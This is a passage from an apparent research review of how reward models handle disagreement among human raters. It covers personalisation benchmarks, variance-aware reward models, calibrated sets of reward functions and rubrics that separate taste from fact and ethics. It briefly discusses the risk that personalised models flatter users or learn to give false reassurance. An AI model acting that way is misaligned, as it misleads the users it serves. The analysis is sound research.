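The best evidence that choices contain something personal comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which did not use fitted weights. The study recruited 32 trained annotators to compare chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each task had 21 annotators, who each made 100 judgements, choosing either response or declaring themselves neutral. The researchers showed a language model one to eight examples from 40 of a person's judgements, sometimes with the person's spoken explanation, and asked it to predict the other 60.

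Averaged over all the variants tested, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. The recommended variant, with eight examples and explanations, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness.

He and colleagues also ran the swap test. Replacing a person's examples with another annotator's lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the examples carried some information about the individual. On harmlessness, there was no gap with one example, but it grew to 4 points with eight, as expected if the model was gradually learning about the person. On helpfulness, the gap was already about 4 points with one example, which is harder to explain by gradual learning.

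The information may reflect how people use the labels more than which responses they like. Among the ten annotators who completed both tasks, the share of comparisons marked neutral in one task correlated strongly with the share in the other (r = 0.73). Raj similarly found that PRISM's raters differ consistently in how they mark. A forced choice between two responses would hide such habits. The method also did not reliably beat always guessing a person's most frequent label.

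In a separate analysis, He and colleagues looked only at judgements that disagreed with the majority of the item's three labellers. These made up 20% of harmlessness judgements and 23% of helpfulness judgements. A system that always predicts the majority gets all of these wrong, whereas theirs got about 36% right. Guessing at random among three labels would get 33% right, so this result is not clear evidence of individual taste.

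When the system departed from the majority on these items, it chose the person's actual label over the other remaining label 62–63% of the time, against 50% by chance. But this need not reflect knowledge of the person. Suppose the majority is neutral but one response is slightly better. An annotator who takes a side will probably pick the better response, and so will a competent model that knows nothing about that annotator. The swap test is more convincing because it changes only whose examples the model sees.

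### Personal needs and other people's judgements

People can also have needs that a generic reward model misses. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points that user wanted the answer to address. For each question, a language model wrote one response that addressed the points and another that avoided them. The reward model has to rank the first response higher. The whole benchmark is test data.

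The correct answer follows from each user's list, because the users never chose between the responses. Without any information about the user, the better reward models scored around 70–75%. When the researchers gave one model the list, it scored 98–99%. Ma, Gao and colleagues attribute the first result to overlap between what one user wants and what makes any answer good. They interpret the gap of more than 20 points between the two results as personal preference.

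However, the benchmark has only one question per user, so it cannot distinguish a user's general preferences from what the question requires. In one example, the user has a problem at work and the list of requirements includes communicating with a supervisor. That requirement may come entirely from the situation, and the same user's next question may call for something different. The gap therefore shows that users have needs a reward model cannot predict, but not that those needs are stable tastes.

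The preferred and rejected responses also differed in ways unrelated to the user. Annotators rated the preferred responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. A simple classifier that saw only how often each response used words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred response 61–65% of the time. Ma, Gao and colleagues rightly conclude that style alone cannot solve the benchmark, but the classifier's accuracy is well above chance.

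The user's history was also hard to use. Adding it to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely requirements. Some of what people want seems predictable from their past, but the prediction has to be about the specific question being asked.

People also find it difficult to judge what suits somebody else. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real chatbot conversations, grouped by internet address to approximate individual users. Three paid annotators, who were not those users, compared generic responses with ones that five language models had adapted to the user's attributes. They rated 54.6% of the adapted responses as no better than the generic ones.

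The researchers then trained reward models to predict these ratings, but the predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. The annotators' own ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. Even so, under the usual assumption that each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a perfect predictor of the shared opinion would correlate at about √0.325, or 0.57, with one annotator and about 0.77 with the average of three. The reward models therefore missed much of what the annotators had in common, as well as anything personal.

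The study by Zhang, Liu and August cannot show whether users had stable preferences because it lacks the users' own verdicts, but it is more informative about how often personal information matters. The annotators thought only about 20% of a user's attributes should affect the answer to a given prompt, even though the researchers had already screened out prompts for which few attributes seemed relevant. The language models selected 40–60%. They also treated passing requests as evidence of lasting traits, for example by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. Fitting a personal reward to a handful of choices carries the same risk.

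People's own writing may reveal more about them than their choices do. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, trained a small ranking model to select the response whose wording overlapped most with what the user had written. It outperformed four general reward models on all nine datasets they tried. Some of that gain could come from learning what reviews or answers in a dataset usually look like, rather than how each user writes. People may also enjoy reading styles they don't write in, so a model's success at matching their writing is only indirect evidence of which responses they prefer.

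### Why the personal terms might add nothing

Scarce data is a good explanation for the null result on PRISM and a partial one for Community Alignment. People with more than 200 comparisons gained nothing from personalisation, which counts against the idea that each person simply supplied too few. But the model also has to learn which qualities people differ on, and that depends on the size of the whole dataset. The 200 raters supplied roughly 27,000 training comparisons in total, while Barreto and colleagues used about 190,000 in their simulations.

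The comparisons may also rarely involve anything people disagree about. If 5% of comparisons divided raters as sharply as in the earlier calculation, perfect knowledge of every user would raise overall accuracy by 2 points. A method that achieved a quarter of this gain would add half a point, which Eldagla and colleagues would probably notice. If only 1% of comparisons were like this, the same method would add a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from noise. This explanation is less plausible for Community Alignment than for PRISM because Community Alignment's opening responses were deliberately varied, but raters may not care about the differences.

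The embeddings are another possible explanation. They came from a reward model trained to predict general preferences, and simulations by Barreto and colleagues suggested that such training does little to capture the qualities that divide people. Reward Basis Decomposition uses rater identities to learn its directions, but it can only choose among directions already in the frozen embedding. A study by He and colleagues, in which a language model read the text itself, found a small individual effect. That is consistent with this explanation, but the study's different labels and small group of annotators could equally account for the effect.

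People may be inconsistent, or their tastes may change with the occasion. A model with one fixed set of weights per person could not distinguish the two. None of these studies asked the same people to repeat their choices. He and colleagues acknowledge that without a delayed retest they do not know the highest accuracy any system could reach.

The raters may mostly agree. The easy transfer between the two halves of Community Alignment is consistent with this, although two halves of a deeply divided population would also have similar averages. The shared direction predicts only about two thirds of choices, so agreement cannot fully explain their choices unless the model fails to capture much of what people agree on. The results so far do not show how much of the remaining third is personal taste and how much is inconsistency.

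### A test that would separate the explanations

Asking people to make the same choices twice would help most. Let z again be a person's chance of preferring the first of two responses. If the two answers are independent given z, the person repeats their choice with probability z² + (1 − z)². Averaging over people and subtracting the chance that two different people agree gives

repeat agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of z.

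If half of a population chooses response A over response B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, people repeat their own choice 82% of the time but agree with each other only 50% of the time. The difference, 0.32, is twice the variance of those probabilities, which is 0.16. If everyone is indifferent, both figures are 50%. Measuring this difference requires no reward model or embedding, so it would show whether stable individual differences exist before anyone tries to model them.

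A study might ask 200 people to judge the same 200 comparisons, half of them ordinary and half written to differ on something likely to divide people, such as religious content. Several weeks later, each person would repeat 100 of them, mixed with new ones to limit the effect of memory. That would give 20,000 repeated choices. If these were independent, the standard error on repeat agreement would be about 0.3 percentage points, small enough to detect a variance in z of 0.01.

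Because everyone would judge the same pairs, researchers could also predict a person's choices from those of people who had chosen similarly on other pairs, as film recommenders do. If this worked and predictions from text embeddings did not, the problem would be the embeddings.

| Explanation | Repeat agreement compared with agreement between people | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | Both high, little difference | One model predicts nearly everyone |
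| Unstable choices | Both low, little difference | More data per person does not help |
| Comparisons seldom touch differences | Clearly higher only on the divisive comparisons | Personalisation helps only there |
| Too few comparisons | Higher | Personal predictions improve with more choices |
| Embeddings discard the signal | Higher | Similar people's choices predict better than embeddings |

Several explanations could hold at once. The divisive comparisons would also have to concern qualities that people encounter in ordinary use. A positive difference would not by itself justify personalisation, since people can differ in how strongly they prefer the same response. Researchers would also need to count how often someone chose the less popular response both times, and check whether that happened more often than inconsistency alone would produce. They can already use Community Alignment's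 shared prompts for a limited test of whether similar raters' choices predict a person's own, but measuring repeat agreement will probably require new data.

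## How contested responses can be found

Even if people have stable tastes, a developer who wants to adapt only contested responses still has to find them. Measuring agreement on a comparison requires several people to judge it, but the cheapest way to cover many people and topics is to give everyone different comparisons. PRISM, for example, has no overlap between raters. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they propose the average user, and suggest that developers either plan for overlap when they collect data or make up for its absence statistically.

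### Getting several judgements of one comparison

A few votes don't reliably show whether a comparison is contested. Suppose each person picks the better response 90% of the time on an agreed comparison, while people split evenly on a divided one. With four votes each, 34% of the agreed comparisons have at least one dissenter, and 12.5% of the divided ones get unanimous votes. With ten votes each, and at least three dissenters required to count a comparison as divided, the error rates fall to 7% and 11%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study in which three people labelled each post for hate speech, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean only that one person misread the post.

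Collecting ten votes on every comparison would be expensive, so a developer can collect ten on a shared subset and one on each of the rest. Community Alignment's shared opening prompts provide such a subset. A model trained on the subset can then predict disagreement on other comparisons, provided the subset resembles what users ask.

The developer can also choose which comparisons should get more votes, a question Baumler and colleagues studied in 2023. A simple version would collect three votes on every comparison and seven more wherever those three differ. If 100 of 1,000 comparisons are divided and 900 agreed, as defined above, about 75 divided and 243 agreed ones would get the extra votes. The total is about 5,200 votes, instead of 10,000 for ten votes on every comparison, but about a quarter of the divided comparisons get no extra votes because their first three match.

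Collaborative filtering, which is also used to recommend films, predicts a rater's missing votes from those of similar raters. If two raters agreed on 18 of the 20 comparisons they shared, one rater's vote on a new comparison is good evidence of how the other would vote. Raters still need to share some comparisons so that their similarity can be measured. The method can also hide disagreement, because a cautious system with little data on a rater will predict the average vote, and the completed data will look more unanimous than real votes would.

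Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried two substitutes for real votes, one of which was people's guesses. Three annotators looked at 150 comparisons from six datasets and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They also sorted the comparisons by whether the prompt had a single correct answer and whether the two responses were paraphrases of each other. An ordinary reward model's predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, but only 0.57 for prompts with several. Whether the responses were paraphrases made almost no difference. Prompts with several acceptable answers therefore seem a sensible place to look for disagreement, although the 0.57 measures agreement with three people's guesses rather than with a real population's preferences.

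The other substitute was a language model. Padmakumar and colleagues sampled ten votes on each training comparison from Llama-3 70B and turned them into a margin:

m = |votes for the first response − 5| / 5.

In a simulated vote of ten samples from one model, a 9–1 split gives a margin m of 0.8 and a 5–5 split gives zero. Training then used the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which pushes the two scores further apart when the vote is one-sided. The correlation with the human estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and hardly changed on the others. But the samples measure how unsure the model is, which may not match how much people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues accept that the evidence for using language models in this way is mixed.

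### Ten reasons why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of real split votes. The researchers obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been released publicly with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. Most of the prompts came from real users.

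The researchers called a comparison diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new comparisons from each dataset. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because one comparison can have several causes.

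| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
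| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as a server, and the other showed a command prompt and waited for input, both reasonable readings of the request. People disagreed about two answers to whether gold or silver makes a better gift because of their length, which was 356 words for one and 53 for the other. They also disagreed, as a matter of aesthetic taste, about two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". In one example involving a refusal, one response called physical punishment of pets unacceptable, while the other listed acceptable ways to do it.

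Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. They found that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses. Many pairs on which everyone agrees also differ in length, so a difference in length does not show that length caused the split. Nobody asked the annotators to choose again, either. By the earlier calculation, a 10% error rate alone would produce a dissenter in about a third of four-vote comparisons. Carelessness is less likely to explain the comparisons with significant preferences on both sides.

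The three researchers also agreed only moderately on causes, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The shares are therefore rough, but they suggest that much of the disagreement among raters has mundane causes.

### Why ordinary reward models miss a split vote

A reward model could in principle signal disagreement by giving two responses similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several standard reward models on the two datasets and found that the models did not do this. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, gave an average gap of 1.57 points when no annotator opposed the majority's choice and 0.86 when most annotators called a tie. When there were significant preferences on both sides, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. Training on every annotator's label instead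 of the majority's did not solve the problem.

The researchers then tested whether models could pick out the comparisons with significant preferences on both sides. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen comparison of this kind as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. With a standard model, the only sign of disagreement is a small gap between the rewards it gives the two responses.

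| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Chance of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

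The standard models did slightly worse than guessing. The models that predict a range of rewards did better, and the new ones lost little or no accuracy in predicting votes.

A detection score of 0.648 is still low. If the model's scores for contested and agreed comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half of the contested comparisons also flags about 30% of the agreed ones. If 15 in every 100 comparisons are contested, about three quarters of those flagged would actually be agreed.

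Even so, a weak detector might be useful. In the earlier example, where 10% of comparisons were divided, personalising everything gained 4 percentage points on the divided comparisons and lost 4 on the agreed ones. Personalising only the comparisons flagged by a detector with these error rates would gain 2 points and lose 1.2, a net gain of 0.8. That assumes personalisation works perfectly on the divided comparisons, which no test on real raters has shown.

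### Predicting the spread as well as the mean

The new mean-and-variance model treats the reward that people give to response A as a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. A person's vote depends on their reward for A minus their reward for B. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. Negative differences beyond the same limits are preferences for B. The developer trains the model so that its predicted share of each kind of vote matches the annotators' votes.

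Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in A's favour. If its standard deviation is 1, the model predicts that 16% of people significantly prefer A and 2% significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, the shares are 37% and 25%. The average is the same, but only the second pair is sharply contested. To flag such pairs, the researchers compute

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B),

where λ is a weight they tune on separate data. A low value means that the spread is large compared with the difference in means. The model that did best on HelpSteer2 instead predicts how likely each score from 1 to 5 is for a response. It treats the response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

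Labels for the strength of preference matter here, because ordinary comparisons cannot determine both a mean and a variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove this for the standard version of the model, in which

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Here r is a response's mean reward, s is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 76%, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction, so even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the scale.

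That ambiguity alone would not change which responses look most divisive, because it scales every spread by the same factor, but it would make a fixed threshold for "contested" meaningless. Sparse data are also a problem, because if a response appears in only one comparison, two means and two standard deviations have to be estimated from a single vote share, with the rest inferred from similar responses. When Fang and colleagues trained the model on comparisons alone, its means and standard deviations remained strongly correlated, a sign that it had not properly separated quality from disagreement.

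Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to each response. One records whether the response is above a low standard of quality, τ₁, and the other whether it is above a high standard, τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who place the response above each standard, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals those shares. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

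The shares of people who place a response above a low standard and above a high one are enough to recover its mean and standard deviation. In this example, the standards are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low standard and 16% place it above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

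Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with split votes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one of them, HelpSteer3. On the standard benchmark RewardBench, accuracy was 79.4% for the Bradley–Terry model, 78.7% for the mean-and-variance model without anchors, and 79.9–83.8% with anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the scores were 60.9%, 60.3% and 61.4–63.0%. After training on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 78.4–82.1%, but at least two of the three anchored versions did worse than the Bradley–Terry model on PPE-P. In tests with a smaller model, using half of the anchor labels gave most of the benefit.

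These gains don't show that the method finds contested responses. The anchors came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from a sample of people. One judge's verdict on a response can't show that 69% of people would find it acceptable, so the estimated spread may partly reflect how hard the judge is to predict. The anchors also contain the judge's information about quality, which could raise accuracy by itself. The main tests measured accuracy and how well predicted probabilities matched outcomes, not whether the model could identify responses that divide people.

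Another weakness of a normal distribution is that it has only one peak. If half of raters give a response 1 out of 5 and half give it 5, the fitted distribution is centred on 3, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that can learn distributions with several peaks. On HelpSteer2's individual ratings, the method predicted several peaks more often when annotators disagreed more. Several peaks are a more direct sign of opposing groups than a large variance, but three to five ratings per response are too few to confirm the distribution's shape for any one response.

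A language model can also output the expected disagreement directly. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model to label text as sarcastic, positive or offensive and to attach a confidence that matches the share of annotators who chose that label. If 60% of annotators call a post offensive and the model gives that label with 90% confidence, its calibration reward falls by 0.3 from a maximum of 1. The same approach might work for pairs of responses, but the study did not test them.

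### Reward functions that split as the raters do

Instead of one reward with a spread, a developer can train several reward functions that disagree with each other as often as people do. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set pairwise calibrated. If 60% of people prefer y to y′, functions carrying 60% of the total weight should score y higher. Write p for the actual share of people who prefer y and p̂ for the weighted share of functions that do. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

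the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε.

This method requires several votes on each training comparison but no record of who cast them. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If a developer could copy the reward functions of k people chosen at random, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, it would be at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 10 percentage points.

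In practice nobody can observe those functions, so Halpern and colleagues build the set step by step. They fit one reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining errors, and readjust the weights after each addition. They tested up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward function that always matches the majority, and gains levelled off at about six. The models also ranked new responses quite differently. On MultiPref, the correlations between their rankings ran from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings.

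The benchmark is easy to beat because it assumes that a single reward function predicts 100% support for the response it scores higher. On a 60–40 vote, that prediction has a squared error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, whereas a single Bradley–Terry model that predicted 60% would have no error. The result shows that a small set of functions can reproduce split votes, but not that a single model can't predict them.

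Without rater identities, the method also cannot identify which preferences go together. Suppose half of people prefer short answers to long ones, and half prefer formal answers to informal ones. One calibrated set has a function that favours short, formal answers and another that favours long, informal ones. A second set pairs short with informal and long with formal. Both sets match the votes when answers differ only in length or only in formality, but they describe different people. If the training comparisons never set length against formality, the data cannot show which set is right. Halpern and colleagues accept that recovering the real distribution of preferences is impossible and aim only to match the votes. Their method can suggest where people split, but matching an individual to one of its functions still requires that person's choices. The method also represents any even split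 as opposing functions, even when the raters were indifferent.

### A test with reward models as raters

If personalisation is useful because people disagree, contested comparisons are the natural place to test it. Barreto and colleagues did this in the first version of their paper, using eight publicly available reward models in place of human raters. Each model had learned an average of many people's preferences, so the models tended to agree. The researchers therefore removed every comparison on which two or fewer of the eight dissented from the majority, which left 23,614 of 60,829 training comparisons and 401 of 985 test comparisons. They then trained on seven of the models and adapted to the eighth, repeating this so that each model served as the new user once.

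Once the new user had made a few dozen choices, the adapted model matched or clearly beat a single reward model. Barreto and colleagues describe personalisation as a "safety net" for minority preferences, citing three of the eight reward models as examples.

Selecting on disagreement enlarges the measured gain because it keeps only the 41% of comparisons with the most room for improvement. The eight raters split 5–3 or 4–4 on each of these, so no single choice could suit more than 62.5% of the raters. On the comparisons that the researchers removed, the majority's choice suited at least 75%. If adaptation raised accuracy by 15 points on the contested comparisons and made no difference on the rest, the gain over the full test set would be about 6 points. It could be smaller, since adaptation can lower accuracy where people agree.

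The selection also used the votes of the reward model playing the new user. If the other seven models split 5–2, the comparison is dropped when the eighth sides with the five, making it 6–2, and kept when it sides with the two, making it 5–3. The majority of the seven is therefore wrong about the new user whenever such a comparison is kept. It is also wrong on every 4–4 split, whichever model plays the new user, because only three of the other seven agree with that user. A single model that had perfectly learned the majority view of its seven raters would be right 62.5% of the time on 5–3 splits and never on 4–4 splits. Selecting comparisons by the other seven raters' votes alone would avoid this, and reporting results on all 985 would show the overall benefit.

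The test supports the narrower claim that adaptation can help where raters clearly differ. But a reward model gives a particular response the same score every time, so none of the disagreement came from inconsistent choices.

### Choosing what to do with a contested response

A system that predicts disagreement does not have to personalise. The best action probably depends on why people disagree, and Wu and Bodhwani advise recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently before deciding what a system should do.

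Adapting to the user, as Barreto and colleagues propose, makes most sense for length, format and technical level. These come up in almost every conversation, so a system has many chances to learn what someone likes. Halpern and colleagues also support matching users to a suitable reward function in some settings, such as personal assistants, but they would offer only a few functions, partly to limit the risk of echo chambers.

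Presenting several views, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, suits questions on which people want to weigh the options. Halpern and colleagues recommend it for open-ended advice, policy discussions and brainstorming. A system with several reward functions can collect a response from each and show them side by side or combine them into one answer. For creative work, Halpern and colleagues suggest picking one reward function at random for each request to keep the output varied. On highly sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, but warn that too many refusals make a system less useful and that a seemingly neutral answer can still be slanted.

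When a prompt is underspecified, a user's past preferences may be a poor guide to what they mean this time. Someone who asks a chatbot to act as a database server might want a description or a simulation, regardless of what they wanted last week. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider it reasonable either to ask for clarification or to cover several interpretations. For refusals, they also mention the possibility of a fixed rule, such as refusing whenever any annotator thinks complying would be unsafe.

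A developer who serves everyone with a single model can avoid divisive responses, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did when they tested cautious scoring. Fang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the estimated spread from each response's mean reward, then chose the best of several responses. Heavier penalties on spread led to chosen responses that scored higher on a separate, stronger reward model. That model is itself a single scoring rule, so the result is little evidence of how well the method serves users with minority tastes.

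Common evaluation methods can discourage some of these policies. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that on MultiPref such a judge picked a winner in 74% of diverging comparisons, about as often as in unanimous ones. On underspecified prompts, another judge's scores averaged 8.5 out of 10 for responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 for responses that asked the user to clarify.

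The researchers also used their best detector to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. They classified 21 as involving a choice between complying and refusing, and eight as underspecified. The benchmark's judge preferred compliance in all 21. In six of the underspecified cases, one of the models asked for clarification, and it lost five times. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend leaving such prompts out of general benchmarks. A judge that sees only the first reply cannot assess whether a clarifying question would have led to a better answer.

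## Separating subjective disagreement from disagreement about facts or ethics

Barreto and colleagues call for rubrics (written instructions for raters) that separate genuine disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts and from departures from "prevalent ethical norms and scientific consensus". They do not want a system to adapt to every contested response, warning that personalised models could otherwise flatter users, reinforce their existing views and polarise opinion. They do not say what such a rubric would contain.

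### What a 70–30 vote can hide

If 70% of raters prefer one response to another, they might be choosing a friendlier tone, repeating a common misconception or taking a side in a moral dispute. The percentage doesn't show which, and collecting more votes would only make the estimate more precise.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much such votes leave open. They describe each comparison by three numbers. The first, μ, is the share of votes for one response minus the share for the other, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Stable disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in their average vote, if a vote for the first response counts as 1 and a vote for the second as −1. Finally, α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if raters could say so. When raters are anonymous and have to pick a response, the votes reveal only μ. Any values of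 α and τ fit the votes as long as

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a 70–30 vote, α could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ could be as high as 0.84. Three very different populations would produce this vote:

| Population | Would say "no preference" | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the first response 70% of the time | 0% | 42% | 42% |
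| 70% always pick the first, 30% always pick the second | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick the first, 60% have no preference and toss a coin | 60% | 42% | 30% |

The gap between the last two columns is half of τ, which restates the earlier formula for repeat agreement. Asking people twice therefore identifies the divided population, and a "no preference" button identifies the one that answers at random. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a developer with both kinds of data could tell when to treat a split as noise, when to personalise and when to ask the user. With only one kind, the developer confused two of the three cases. The button may matter a good deal in practice, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often reflect no real preference.

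Even these richer data cannot distinguish disagreements about taste from disagreements about fact. Someone who believes a misconception will repeat it next month without hesitating, so disagreement over a misconception would look like a good case for personalisation. Saravanan and colleagues say that stable disagreement is not always pluralism worth preserving.

### Kinds of disagreement

An example of each kind shows what a rubric would have to separate.

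| Kind | Comparison | Why raters differ |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Two correct explanations of how to descale a kettle, one chatty and one terse | They like different styles |
| Fact | One response says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye, the other says it is not | Some believe a misconception |
| Ethics | A user has learned that her friend's husband is having an affair. One response advises telling the friend, the other advises staying out of it | They weigh honesty and loyalty differently |
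| Misreading or carelessness | A user asks for a cake recipe without nuts, and one of the two recipes contains almonds | Some missed the word "without" |
| Mixed | A user asks whether antibiotics will cure her cold. One response says bluntly that they won't, the other says kindly that they probably will | Some want kindness, some believe the false answer |

Most of the causes listed in *Diverging Preferences*, such as length and format, belong in the first row. The affair case is a moral dispute in which neither side breaks a widely held norm, so it counts as legitimate disagreement. If the user had instead asked for a message to humiliate her friend in public, a rater who preferred the response containing it would be defending something most people consider wrong.

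The mixed case is the most awkward for training. A reward model fitted to people who chose a kind answer that wrongly said antibiotics cure colds may learn to reward the kindness or the false claim. A developer who then personalised responses for these people could give false reassurance to someone who only wanted a kind tone.

Philosophers call a disagreement faultless when one person asserts what another denies and neither has made a mistake. A dispute over whether liquorice is delicious is a typical candidate. Some philosophers object that the two people are only reporting their own reactions and so don't really contradict each other, but either way there is no error to correct. A factual dispute about the Great Wall is clearly not faultless, while philosophers disagree about whether moral disputes can be.

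Asking the public also does little to settle which moral disputes are matters of opinion. In a 2008 study, the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told people that somebody disagreed with them about a statement and asked whether the other person must be mistaken. People treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and much more objective than tastes, though their answers varied from one moral issue to another. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, cites the study as evidence that people conflate moral and factual claims. "Conflate" implies that people are making a mistake, but some philosophers think there are moral facts. If a rubric asked raters to mark which disputes are matters of opinion, they would disagree about that as well as about the original dispute.

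Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, avoid this by sorting whole tasks instead of individual disputes. Tasks with an observable answer, such as counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, are at one end of their scale, and disagreement on them is error. Tasks such as image classification are in the middle, because instructions can define them well but some images are truly ambiguous. Judgments that draw on a rater's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a text is sexist, are at the other end, and Kraus and Kroll would keep disagreement about these. They also warn against using detailed rules to force agreement. They retell a cautionary tale in which researchers devised a scheme for classifying violence on television that produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama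 *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The scale works for tasks with a single question. Choosing between two chatbot responses can involve an observable fact, an ambiguous request and a moral judgment at once, so the rubric has to separate them within one comparison. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) includes a rubric that partly does this. Raters are told to treat invented quotations, studies and statistics as critical errors that usually outweigh a response's good qualities, and to call a tie when the differences are minor or stylistic. The first rule protects factual accuracy, but the tie rule discards the tastes that a personalised model is supposed to learn.

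### Asking raters for their reasons

A rater who misread the question will often notice when looking at it again. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this in *VariErr NLI* to separate mistakes from real variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a sentence explaining each label. The pairs came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation.

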